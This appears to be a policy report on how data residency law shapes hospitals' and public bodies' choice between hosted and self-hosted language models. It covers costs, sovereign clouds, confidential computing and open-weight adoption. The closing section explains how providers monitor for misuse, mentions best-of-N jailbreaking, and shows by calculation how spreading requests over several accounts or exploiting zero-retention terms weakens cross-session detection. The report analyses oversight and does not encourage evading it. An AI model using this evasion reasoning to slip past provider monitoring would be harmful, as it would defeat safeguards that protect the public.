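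The choice of region also limits the choice of model. In November 2026 the only language models with inference in the Emirates were GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol was available with American or European residency but not in the other eight regions, so a British hospital that insisted on British storage had to use an older model. A location rule can therefore leave an institution with a weaker model even if it never considers self-hosting.

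The metadata that may leave the region, which OpenAI calls system data, also includes support requests and the schema for structured output, a template listing the fields the model fills in. A template with a field for HIV status reveals little by itself, but if a programmer writes a patient's name into the template, the guarantee doesn't cover the name.

Decryption is another weak point, because OpenAI does not promise to decrypt requests inside the region when they are sent to its UAE address. A hospital in Dubai should ask where its requests will be decrypted before it sends any patient letters.

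ChatGPT Edu and ChatGPT Enterprise come with a narrower guarantee at no extra charge. According to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, inference residency covers only the work GPUs do on customer content. Ordinary processors elsewhere may route requests and extract text from uploaded PDF or Word files. If a doctor in Paris uploads a discharge letter, a computer outside Europe may extract its full text before a European GPU summarises it. This may be acceptable to a university with its own storage policy, but it would probably breach a strict localisation law.

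In November 2026, Anthropic's own API still offered only American or worldwide inference. An administrator can block worldwide routing for a whole workspace, and each answer includes a field that shows where inference ran. A hospital that needs inference in Europe has to use Claude through a cloud company instead. Amazon and Google have run Claude models in European data centres since 2024, and they set their own regional prices. The hospital then depends on which models the cloud company offers in each region. The cloud company may also spread requests over several EU countries. Germany's section 393 allows this, but a rule that requires processing within one country does not.

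For the German hospital in the earlier examples, regional inference means using the first system, an American provider's server in Frankfurt, and does not change American authorities' legal access to the data. OpenAI lets customers encrypt stored content with keys from an outside key service, but it still needs readable text during inference. The supported key services belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a hospital that wants to exclude American companies gains little from this encryption.

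### Sovereign clouds run by a local partner

Some sovereign clouds remove the foreign company from daily operation. In Google Cloud Dedicated, for example, a local partner runs Google's technology. In November 2026, Google announced plans to add its Gemini models to this cloud, according to the Taiwanese news report *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026). The partner can keep the system running for up to 12 months without any connection to Google, and in extreme cases it can block software updates. Blocking updates protects confidentiality as well as continuity, because a government could order Google to send an update that changes how the system handles prompts. Customers or the partner can also keep the root encryption keys outside Google's infrastructure.

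This arrangement improves on the second test case, in which a European firm rents machines from an American cloud company. If Google's staff cannot get into the partner's system, an American order to Google would yield little patient data. That protection depends largely on who owns the partner and whether its engineers can properly inspect the updates they accept. The 12-month limit also means that a hospital could not stay on a disconnected system permanently. A year is enough for an orderly move, though, and the EU's proposed cloud act would also give public bodies a year to change supplier.

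Google has set no launch date for the plan, so it was premature for Marianne Janik, a Google vice president, to present it as an end to the choice between leading AI and control. According to 葉, Google has also warned partners that Gemini will need separate approval in countries such as France, and that they cannot promise existing certifications will cover it. A French hospital therefore cannot yet plan on using it.

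### Closed models on the customer's premises

Google sells Gemini for customers to run on their own premises. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* (2025) described it as the first proprietary frontier model available on premises, at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer their latest models that way. In August 2025, Google released an air-gapped version, which needs no outside connection, and began testing a connected one, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025).

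In the connected version, Google keeps considerable control over a machine the customer owns. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer buys and maintains the hardware, while Google supplies, installs and manages the software. The hardware must be a specific Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, which typically costs several hundred thousand dollars. It also needs an internet connection with a download speed of at least 1 gigabit per second, according to Google Cloud's *Installation requirements*.

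Google Cloud's *How it works* explains why the connection has to be permanent. The model runs inside confidential virtual machines, which encrypt their memory, and a remote service continually checks that nobody has tampered with them. If the server loses contact with Google for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until the connection returns. A hospital could therefore lose access to its model because of a cut cable, a dispute with Google or an American order to end the service. In June 2026 the only model available in this version was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast, lighter model from the previous year.

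Google states that customers keep all their data on their premises. This satisfies residency and probably strict localisation. Foreign access is harder to rule out than in the fourth test case, where an American vendor's closed model runs on an offline server. The hospital would need to know what the software sends to Google and whether an update could make it send more. Because Google manages the software, the arrangement is not clearly self-hosting.

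The air-gapped version comes closer to the fourth case, and an institution that operates it by itself is self-hosting. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash became generally available on it in October 2026 and that customers can run open models such as Gemma and Mistral on the same machines. A search tool, still in preview, lets staff ask questions about their own documents, audio and video without sending any of it outside. Google aims these products at defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure, so they are probably not meant for an ordinary hospital.

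In February 2026, Microsoft announced that its local cloud software and its email and document servers could run without a cloud connection (Microsoft, 2026). Its Foundry Local software can also run large AI models on disconnected hardware at the customer's site. ITPro's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella talks up sovereign cloud credentials* reports that only "qualified customers" can use these models.

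### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect text during inference, which ordinary encryption cannot do. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory so that the machine's owner cannot read it. When the area starts up, the chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software inside. A hospital's program compares this fingerprint with the one it expects and sends nothing if they differ. If they match, the program sends the prompt and receives the answer over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area, so only the verified server can decrypt the prompt. Google Cloud provides software that works this way for hosted models.

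If everything works, the provider's staff and the data centre's owner handle only encrypted text. That would strengthen the first two test cases considerably, because the CLOUD Act does not require a company to be able to decrypt what it holds. However, the software inside the protected area reads the prompt and could log it or send it on. A matching fingerprint is therefore reassuring only if someone independent has inspected that version of the software.

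The hospital also has to trust the hardware. The keys used to verify a chip come from its maker, usually an American company, and the data centre's owner has physical access to the machine. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University attached equipment costing under $1,000 to a machine's memory and extracted keys from Intel's and AMD's protected areas. Few criminals could do this inside a guarded data centre, but the owner could, which matters to a hospital worried that foreign authorities might order the owner to hand over data.

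Confidential computing does not remove the legal duties that come with using an outside company. HHS treats a cloud company as a business associate even when it cannot view the data, and SecNumCloud limits foreign shareholdings regardless of encryption. Confidential computing should help most as one of the additional safeguards that Schrems II can require. In 2021 the EDPB could not identify an effective technical safeguard for a cloud company that needs unencrypted data, but a well-inspected secure enclave may now be one.

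### Removing identifiers

An institution can send the provider less personal data instead of restricting the provider. A redaction proxy is a program inside the institution's network that checks each request to a hosted model and replaces names, addresses and other identifiers with placeholders such as "PATIENT_1". The list that links placeholders to people stays inside the network. The proxy can restore the names when the answer comes back, so that a doctor, for example, sees a summary with the patient's name in it.

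*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a working system that checks the identity of applicants for consumer credit. The system extracted only the fields that the check required, and a proxy removed or replaced the personal details in them before anything went to the model. About four in five cases finished on the same day. The others went to human reviewers, some because the model had seen too little of the document to deal with anything unusual.

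The method suits a discharge letter less well because the letter is mostly free text, and no free text reached the model in the credit system. The proxy would have to let the text through and recognise every phrase that could identify the patient, including "the mayor's wife" or "the only survivor of the crash". It can also remove too much. If it mistakes Parkinson or Hodgkin for a patient's surname, the diagnosis won't reach the model.

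When the proxy misses a name, the provider receives it and the hospital gets no warning. Guda and colleagues prove that their audit program detects every breach of their rules, but the proof assumes that the personal-data detector makes no mistakes. If the detector overlooks a name, the audit records the request as clean. The proxy must also run in the permitted territory, or the data will cross the border before the proxy can remove anything.

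A letter without names can still be personal data if the diagnosis and dates identify the patient. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that data with names replaced by tokens is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people. The letter remains personal data for the hospital, because the hospital has the list that matches tokens to names.

### Routing requests by sensitivity

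Routing leaves a request unchanged and selects which model receives it. In *ComplianceGate*, Dey (2026) proposes a small classifier that reads each request before any large model does. Dey fine-tuned the classifier, which has about 134 million parameters, on 50,000 examples from financial services. It assigns one of six labels, which combine three levels of complexity with whether the request contains personal information. Requests with personal information go to a model in the permitted territory, and the rest can go elsewhere. Simple requests go to small models and complex ones to large models. If the classifier is less than 80 percent confident, the system treats the request as complex and containing personal information, and keeps it in the permitted territory.

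The classifier takes 7 milliseconds and is right 99.2 percent of the time, according to Dey. For a hospital with 10,000 requests a month, that would mean about 80 wrong labels. Many would only confuse two levels of complexity, which does no legal harm. But if the classifier labels a personal request as harmless, the request may go abroad, which Dey acknowledges could violate a residency rule. The 80 percent threshold does not prevent this when the classifier is confident in a wrong label, because it only catches cases in which the classifier is unsure.

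Longer texts present a bigger problem, because the classifier reads only the first 128 tokens, about 100 English words. Dey considers this sufficient for typical queries, and the test queries averaged at most 33 tokens. But if a doctor types a general question and pastes two pages of notes underneath, the patient's name may come after that cutoff. The classifier also handles only English. Dey ran all the tests in one American cloud region, so the results show savings in time and money but don't show that personal requests stayed within a border.

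Routing also needs a local model for sensitive requests, either a provider's regional service or a self-hosted model. Most of a hospital doctor's requests concern a patient, so nearly all would stay local and the hospital would gain little. A university or a town hall could benefit more, because its staff also ask for help with public notices, translations and code. Using small models for easy questions cut costs by 33 to 52 percent in Dey's benchmark, depending on the mix of questions.

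### Demands that only self-hosting meets

All these options can satisfy a rule about storage alone. The table compares them on harder demands, again for a German hospital.

| Option | Strict localisation | Bar on foreign legal access | If the foreign supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional storage | Not met | Not met | Service ends |
| Regional inference | Met if all other processing also stays in Germany | Not met | Service ends |
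| Sovereign cloud run by a partner | Met if the partner works only in Germany | Met if the partner is truly independent | Works for up to 12 months |
| Connected closed model on the premises | Met if no patient data reaches the vendor | Uncertain | Stops after 30 minutes without a signal |
| Air-gapped closed model on the premises | Met | Met while the vendor holds no data | Works until the licence ends |
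| Confidential computing | Depends on the server's location | Stronger, but not certain | Service ends |
| Removing identifiers | Met if the text no longer identifies anyone | Met on the same condition | Service ends |

Only self-hosting satisfies a rule that bars outside companies from receiving readable data, however well they protect it. Confidential computing comes close, but software that someone else supplies and runs still reads the text. None of the laws discussed above goes this far for ordinary patient, benefit or student records. Such a rule is more likely to arise from the use of a government network that no approved service reaches, a confidentiality promise to research partners, or an institution's own security policy.

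A rule against foreign legal access leads to self-hosting only if no European provider or well-separated sovereign cloud offers a good enough model.

Some public bodies also need a model that no foreign supplier can switch off. Open weights meet this need, and a domestic cloud company can keep a copy and run it for the institution. If that company fails, another can run the same model.

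## Whether the law causes the move to self-hosting

Set out as an argument, the claim that data law drives institutions to self-host has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The law restricts what the institution may do with its data.
2. No hosted service satisfies the restriction.
3. An open-weight model is good enough for the task.
4. The institution can afford to run that model.
5. Therefore, the institution self-hosts.

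Even if every premise holds, the institution could go without a language model or install a closed one on site. But people do reason roughly like this, so the premises are worth testing.

The first premise is usually true. Hospitals, public bodies and schools all hold legally restricted data, and Mozilla, which advocates open models, counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing of critical workloads. The second premise is weaker, because a restriction on foreign processing still allows domestic hosted services, and none of the health, government and education laws described above rules out every hosted service for ordinary records.

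Some writers defend the second premise by overstating the law. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (Avini and Trez, 2026) argues that rules in regulated sectors "prohibit sending primary operational data to external inference endpoints", and names Brazil's data protection law, the GDPR and HIPAA. None of the three contains such a general prohibition. HIPAA and the GDPR allow hosted services on certain conditions, and the Brazilian law lets organisations use outside processors. Avini is affiliated with a company, Care Intelligence, as well as a university, and the paper proposes a system designed around local deployment.

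The third and fourth premises have to be true of the same model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, as one of the strongest open-weight models, with 2.8 trillion parameters. At 2 gigabytes per billion parameters, it would need 5,600 gigabytes of GPU memory, or 70 GPUs like the single one in Magdeburg. Quantisation might halve that. A hospital that self-hosts will almost certainly run a much smaller model, so evidence that the best open-weight models rival closed ones doesn't establish the third premise for that hospital.

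### Compulsion, caution and justification

The law can still influence a choice that it does not dictate. It compels self-hosting only when an institution has no lawful hosted alternative.

Legal uncertainty probably affects more institutions than outright prohibition does. If a German hospital cannot tell whether theoretical access from India breaches section 393, its data protection officer may recommend a local server even though a hosted service would probably be lawful. The officer also has a personal reason to be cautious, because people will blame the officer for a breach but seldom for a useful service that the hospital never bought. Denmark's warning that municipalities could be criminally liable for vague transfer terms is likely to make officials even more cautious.

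An institution may also cite the law to justify a choice it made for other reasons. A legal requirement is easier to defend to a budget committee than a wish for independence or a research team's interest in having its own machines.

One way to tell these cases apart is to ask what an institution would do if the regulator declared a particular hosted service lawful. A cautious institution would buy the service, while one that had used the law as a justification would find another reason to keep its server. If the law compelled self-hosting, the regulator could not truthfully declare the service lawful. By this test, Magdeburg's choice looks mostly voluntary, because a business contract would have met the team's objection about training but not its wish for independence. This judgement is based on what the team wrote, since nobody has asked it the question in this form.

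### A break-even calculation

Self-hosting saves money once an institution processes enough text. The monthly break-even volume is the fixed monthly cost of self-hosting divided by the saving per token.

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which gpt-oss-120B, a medium-sized open-weight model from OpenAI, runs on two Nvidia A100 GPUs that cost $30,000 together. Spread over three years, that is $833 a month. Electricity adds $88 a month if each GPU draws 400 watts around the clock at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. The paper leaves out staff costs. Adding an assumed $5,000 a month for half an engineer's time, including overheads, brings the fixed cost to $5,921 a month.

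OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 in 2025. Pan and colleagues assume two output tokens for every input token, which gives an average price of $7.08 per million tokens. The fixed cost of self-hosting, $5,921 a month, already includes electricity, so an institution saves the full $7.08 on every million tokens it moves from GPT-5 to its own hardware. It breaks even at about 836 million tokens a month.

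The server cannot produce that much. At 220 tokens per second, it makes about 139 million tokens in a month of office hours, or 578 million running nonstop. Without the engineer, the break-even volume is 130 million, so the server would have to be busy for about 93 percent of office hours. If it were busy for only a quarter of them, it would save about $247 a month, while hardware and electricity would cost $921.

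The result depends heavily on which hosted model the server replaces. Vercel, which routes requests between applications and models, reports in *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) that open-weight models cost about a seventh as much per token as frontier models in July 2026. The table's last row applies that ratio to GPT-5's 2025 price, so it is only a rough guide.

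| Hosted model replaced | Price per million tokens | Break-even without staff | Break-even with staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $7.08 | 130 million a month | 836 million a month |
| Claude 4 Opus | $55.00 | 17 million a month | 108 million a month |
| Hosted open-weight model | $1.01 | 910 million a month | 5,850 million a month |

Self-hosting saves money for an institution that would otherwise send a large volume of text to the most expensive model, if gpt-oss-120B can do the same work. It compares worst on cost with a hosted open-weight model, which is the fairest comparison because the institution could use the same weights either way.

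Some of the assumptions are debatable. An institution that summarises long documents has far more input than output. With four input tokens for each output token, GPT-5 costs $3.00 per million tokens, and the break-even volume, including staff, more than doubles. On the other hand, better serving software could raise the server's output two- to fourfold, judging by results cited in *Viability and Performance of a Private LLM Server for SMBs* (Khalil, Heilles and colleagues, 2025). Even four times the output would not reach 836 million tokens in office hours, but it would if the server also ran at night. That schedule suits a national service with queued jobs better than a hospital ward. A larger service can also spread the engineer's salary over many more users.

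Pan and colleagues are more optimistic about small models, which they expect to pay for themselves within about three months on a $2,000 GPU. They assume that the GPU is fully used during office hours and that staff cost nothing. Khalil and colleagues tested that GPU, an RTX 5090, with a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One user received 192 tokens per second. With four users, each received 47, and the average wait for a complete answer rose from about 10 seconds to 58. A small office might accept that wait, but a hospital would need more machines.

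Data residency law can make hosted models more expensive through regional processing fees and legal work. OpenAI's 10 percent surcharge for regional processing lowers the break-even volume against GPT-5 from 836 million to 760 million tokens a month, but the Magdeburg server can produce only about 23 million at its team's assumed rate. An institution of that size would pay about $160 a month for GPT-5, compared with about $5,900 for a server and half an engineer. Legal work could matter more than the surcharge. Contracts, assessments and possible disputes would have to cost more than $5,700 a month to make self-hosting cheaper, which seems unlikely for one routine contract, though a long dispute with a regulator could cost that much. Hospitals that share legal advice or a framework contract would pay less.

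### Motives other than data law

Price is a good reason to use open-weight models, but it is a poor reason for most institutions to self-host them because their usage is too low. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, published by the Open Source Initiative, which promotes open-source software, attributes a significant share of the growth in open models to cost and performance. A hospital can get that saving by using an open-weight model hosted by a cloud company.

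Customisation does not require self-hosting. According to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026), Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for other companies, says more than 95 percent of its traffic comes from models specialised on customers' own data. An institution has a stronger reason to self-host if it wants to change the model in ways the host doesn't support, or if the old records it would use for training are not allowed to leave the building.

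Using a model on a network without an internet connection requires hosting it on that network, whether the model is open or closed. This practical need would exist without any residency law, although a classification rule may be why the network is isolated.

A hospital that has tested a model may also want it to stay the same. *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research* (2026) lists lock-in, loss of privacy and opaque, unpredictable updates among the risks of commercial models. Open weights remove the risk that a provider changes the model unannounced, as long as the institution or its host keeps the same version and settings.

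In *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), Lee, Howison and colleagues study an online forum for people who run models on their own machines. They find that members value autonomy, privacy, experimentation and protection from unstable platforms, but are put off by weaker performance and the difficulty of learning the tools. The discussions date from March 2023 to January 2025. Many members are enthusiasts, so the forum is a poor guide to how a hospital board decides, but it does show that people want local models even when no residency law applies to them.

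### The suspension of Fable 5

Fear of losing access to hosted models became much more concrete in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic received the order on June 12 and disabled both models for every customer that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records that the government withdrew the order on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

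The order restricted who could use the model, so storing or processing data in Europe would not have protected a customer. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called it a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. In Birchall's *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (2026), Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, said that almost nobody had taken the possibility of such a cut-off seriously before.

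For most institutions, though, a second hosted model would have been a cheaper safeguard than running their own server. The suspension lasted less than three weeks, and many users moved to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. A second American model would not help if the US government restricted all American providers at once. An institution that fears this could have a domestic cloud company run an open-weight model only when needed, which costs less than running its own machines all year.

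Open weights are also an incomplete safeguard. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which argues for fully open models, notes that an organisation can keep using a model it has downloaded, but the developer may stop publishing new versions or attach stricter terms. The organisation may then be unable to take the model further, because weights alone do not let it rebuild the model with different training data. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open weights as one of several safeguards but find them more politically exposed than people assume. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and some governments already restrict their use.

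It is hard to tell whether the suspension moved anyone to open-weight models. On Vercel's service, the open-weight share of tokens rose from 11 percent in April to 29 percent in June and 36 percent in July, but the rise began before the order. Use of Fable 5 returned almost exactly to its earlier daily level in July, although nine in ten of the teams then using it were new to it. The high share of new teams is weak evidence that earlier customers lost trust, because the model had been on sale for only three days before the suspension and most eventual customers had hardly had time to try it.

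### How widely organisations use open-weight models

Usage records are generally better evidence than surveys because they show what customers ran rather than what they remember or intend. The growth on Vercel's service continued into August, when open-weight models reached a record 62 percent of tokens on one day, according to Constellation Research. But they accounted for only 8.6 percent of spending in July.

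Vercel's monthly figures for open-weight models include only those that four Chinese developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) serve themselves. This is all hosted use, which a customer worried about foreign access to its data would be unlikely to choose. Price is a much more likely cause of that growth than data law. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a similar service, found that proprietary models from outside China averaged about 70 percent of use over the 13 months to November 2025. Spending records from the payments company Ramp also point to hosted use. Fortune (2026) reports that the share of Ramp's AI-buying customers that paid for platforms serving open and Chinese models rose from 4.5 percent in January to 6.1 percent in July.

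None of these records can measure self-hosting, because a model on a hospital's own server sends nothing through a gateway and generates no bill for tokens. Surveys are the main alternative, and their results depend heavily on the question asked.

Menlo Ventures (2025) asked companies what share of their AI workloads used each model, and weighted the answers by the size of each application. Llama's share was 9 percent and DeepSeek's was 1 percent. The sample was 150 technical decision-makers, and Menlo is a substantial investor in Anthropic, as TechBriefly (2025) reports. Keenable's automatically compiled table, *There is no single open-vs-proprietary share*, lists the total open-source share in Menlo's successive surveys as 19 percent in 2024, 13 percent in mid-2025 and 11 percent in late 2025.

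The research company SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers in May 2026 and found far higher numbers, because they asked whether developers used open models at all. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that among developers adding AI to their applications, 79 percent used open models, 71 percent used closed ones and half used both. Only 51 percent of open-model users ran them in production, compared with 63 percent of closed-model users. Developers mostly blamed deployment, maintenance and infrastructure costs for the lower production use, and seldom the models' performance. For ordinary software, though not for medicine, this supports the third premise of the causal argument. It also counts against the fourth.

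Concern about data does not always lead organisations to choose open-weight models. The investment firm a16z, which has a stake in OpenAI, surveyed technology chiefs at large companies and found that more than a third preferred proprietary models. The Decoder lists data security among their reasons. These companies seem to trust a large provider's security more than their own. Another survey, by CUDO Compute, which sells cloud computing capacity, found that geopolitical instability was pushing 46 percent of British organisations to keep AI workloads in their home market. A domestic cloud would let them do that without self-hosting. Birchall also reports that 43 percent in the CUDO survey put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty.

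None of these figures is specific to hospitals, public bodies or schools, and none separates models run on an organisation's own machines from the same models hosted by a cloud company. Constellation Research forecasts that companies will adopt open weights faster than self-hosting, which fits the gateway data.

Research papers give only a partial picture of which models universities use. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that open-weight models made up 59.3 percent of model uses in papers that worked with several model families. Researchers often include a model only for comparison, so this figure overstates how many rely on open-weight models. *Early Reflections* found that 40.5 percent of software engineering papers in a conference's industry track used only commercial models, compared with 21.2 percent in its research track. Companies and universities in the same country face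 much the same privacy law, so the difference more likely reflects what each group needs, such as results that other researchers can reproduce.

### Isolating the law's effect

A researcher could estimate the law's effect by comparing the change in self-hosting at institutions the law covers with the change at similar institutions it does not cover. As an invented example, suppose self-hosting rose from 10 to 25 percent among German hospitals after section 393 took effect in July 2024. Over the same period, it rose from 10 to 20 percent among Austrian hospitals, which are under the GDPR but not section 393. The estimated effect of section 393 would be 5 percentage points. The other 10 points of the German increase would reflect causes common to both countries, such as better open-weight models after DeepSeek's R1. This estimate would be valid only if self-hosting would have risen equally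 in both groups without section 393.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) applies this design to the Fable 5 suspension. It compares how often code changes were merged into a project for people who lost Fable 5 and people who used Opus 4.8 throughout. It also compares the groups across two periods when neither had Fable 5, to check whether their merge rates moved together. The study concerns coding output, not hosting, but the same check would suit a study of hospitals.

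None of the surveys or usage records above makes such a comparison for a residency law. The nearest figures come from *Early Reflections*. Among papers that used language models, 34.1 percent of those exclusively from Chinese institutions used only open models, compared with 25.0 percent of those exclusively from American institutions. China has the stricter localisation rules, but it also lacks the leading American services, so the law may not explain the difference.

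Texas would be a good place to test whether caution leads hospitals to self-host, because hosted American models can satisfy the state's storage rule. If self-hosting has risen faster in Texas hospitals than in those of neighbouring states since January 2026, legal compulsion is very unlikely to be the reason, and uncertainty about foreign inference is a likely one. The Emirates would allow a test of the second premise, because OpenAI now runs some models there. If Dubai hospitals kept buying their own servers after that service opened, the lack of a lawful hosted model was probably not what had kept them from using one.

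## What a provider's safety monitoring sees and how residency limits it

An institution that self-hosts gives up a provider's monitoring for misuse. An institution that uses a hosted model can also lose part of this monitoring, because regional storage and privacy terms often limit what the provider may keep. How much it loses depends on which monitoring steps rely on stored text.

### From classifiers to suspended accounts

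Monitoring begins while the model is answering. Classifiers, models trained to recognise particular kinds of content, score each prompt and response for signs of misuse, such as fraud or writing malware. According to C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude*, a summary of Anthropic's methods, the company can then change the model's instructions mid-conversation or block an answer. This step needs only the text the provider is already processing, so it continues under zero data retention. Under those terms, Anthropic normally discards the text but keeps the classifier results to enforce its usage policy.

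Unless the customer's terms forbid it, the provider also keeps an abuse-monitoring log so that it can review requests that seemed harmless at first. Some services, such as OpenAI's audio transcription, produce no such log. A doctor's dictation therefore does not appear in the log, but a later request to summarise the transcript does by default.

Cross-session detection compares requests over time or across accounts. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from an engineer doing ordinary work, but together they may point to a planned attack. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes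 best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work.

A hospital is more likely to have its passwords or API keys stolen. Each request from the thief may look like the hospital's own work. A sudden change in the volume, timing or subject of requests could reveal the theft, but only to someone who can compare the new requests with earlier ones.

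When automated systems flag a conversation, a person may review it. At Anthropic, only a small group of approved reviewers can open retained conversations, and the company records every access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. The provider then decides whether to warn the customer, close the account or do nothing.

The last steps are harder when many people at an institution share one account. When GWDG, the computing centre behind Chat AI, forwards a prompt to Microsoft, it leaves out the user's identity. Microsoft cannot tell from the prompts whether ten worrying requests came from one student or from ten, and suspending the account would cut off everyone who relies on it.

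### A calculation with ten requests

A calculation shows how much a provider can miss by looking at requests one at a time. Suppose the odds that an account belongs to an attacker are 1 in 100,000, and the account sends ten requests, each of which an attacker is twice as likely as an ordinary user to send. If the requests are independent, each one doubles the odds under Bayes' rule.

After one request, the odds are 2 in 100,000, or 1 in 50,000, which is too low for any sensible provider to act on. After ten, they are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, in 100,000, about 1 in 98. If a classifier judges each request separately, the odds stay at 1 in 50,000 however many requests the attacker sends. If the provider links requests only within an account, an attacker can spread the ten requests evenly over five accounts, and the odds for each account are then only 1 in 25,000.

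At odds of 1 in 98, for every attacker who shows this pattern, about 98 innocent accounts show it too. Those odds justify a closer look but not an automatic suspension, so providers want people to review flags. With 17 such requests, the account would be slightly more likely than not to belong to an attacker.

Treating the requests as independent overstates the evidence, because a hospital's security officer who asks about one weakness will probably ask about related ones. If the ten requests were worth only four independent ones, the odds would be 1 in 6,250. But real systems can also use evidence that shifts the odds by much more than a factor of two, such as a login from an unfamiliar country. These numbers illustrate why providers want to store text and are not an estimate of how common misuse is.

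### Limits that come with regional storage

OpenAI's regional storage often excludes the logs that cross-session detection needs. To store data in any of the nine regions outside the United States, a customer must get OpenAI's approval for special abuse-monitoring terms and sign an amendment on retention. One likely reason is that keeping text out of the logs is easier than running separate logs and review teams in every region.

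In eight of the nine regions, the customer must use either Modified Abuse Monitoring or zero data retention, both of which keep prompts and responses out of the abuse-monitoring log. Modified Abuse Monitoring still lets other features store text for the customer's convenience. Zero data retention switches off this storage for the main text interfaces and does not cover features that depend on it. A British hospital with Modified Abuse Monitoring may therefore have a month of responses stored at OpenAI, none of which appear in the log OpenAI uses to find misuse. OpenAI makes customers with either arrangement responsible for their users' compliance with its policies.

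OpenAI allows two further arrangements in the European region, Private Retention with Private Safety Processing and Safety Retention. Both let OpenAI keep some text for monitoring. The table compares all six of OpenAI's arrangements. It does not cover suspected child abuse images, which have their own rule.

| Arrangement | Text kept for safety monitoring | Can OpenAI's reviewers read it? |
|---|---|---|
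| Default | In OpenAI's log for up to 30 days, sometimes longer | Yes, for permitted purposes |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | None | No |
| Zero data retention | None | No |
| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | On storage the customer controls | No, unless the customer shares it |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted on OpenAI's infrastructure | Only if the law requires it |
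| Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag | Yes |

OpenAI reserves the right to impose the last two arrangements by telling a specific customer, in writing and in advance, that a model is no longer eligible for zero data retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring. It can impose Safety Retention only when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk. A British hospital that received such a notice might have to give up either the model or British storage, because OpenAI does not list either arrangement for its British region.

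Under Private Retention, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review. If that is all it keeps, slow attacks could go undetected. If OpenAI sampled one request in ten, it would hold on average only one of the ten requests in the calculation above, unless its classifiers had flagged the others individually.

American health privacy law does not require hospitals to choose the arrangements with less monitoring. OpenAI lets customers with a suitable business associate agreement process patient data under Private Retention and Safety Retention, even though it keeps some of the text. The limits in the other regions come from OpenAI's terms, and a hospital may accept them simply because its own policy calls for local storage.

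### The dispute over retention for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic chose more monitoring and less privacy when it released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. It required prompts and responses to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered the two models. Both are covered models, which Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines as models with substantially greater capabilities than earlier generations and an elevated risk if someone misuses them. Anthropic later added Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and the corresponding Mythos models to the list.

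The rule overrode some customers' existing zero-retention terms. To use Fable 5 through Anthropic's own API, a customer had to turn on retention for a particular workspace. The customer's other workspaces and older Claude models kept their existing terms. In Microsoft's cloud, the customer had to create a separate subscription. On Amazon's Bedrock and Google's agent platform, the retained text stayed with the cloud company.

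Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, declined to run its verified tests because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives further reasons. Businesses may have to notify all their customers and change contracts if another company stores their data. Some must also follow rules about who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. These customers generally accepted the case for monitoring but wanted their own staff to review the material.

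Anthropic had predicted in an August risk report that its retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. But it called retention essential for detecting attacks that span many requests.

On August 19, OpenAI previewed a different approach, Private Safety Processing, which it was then testing with early customers. The system looks for patterns across related requests without giving OpenAI's staff access to the text. OpenAI presented it as a way to keep offering zero data retention for its most capable models. It also said that some recent releases had required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content, a clear reference to Anthropic, which it didn't name.

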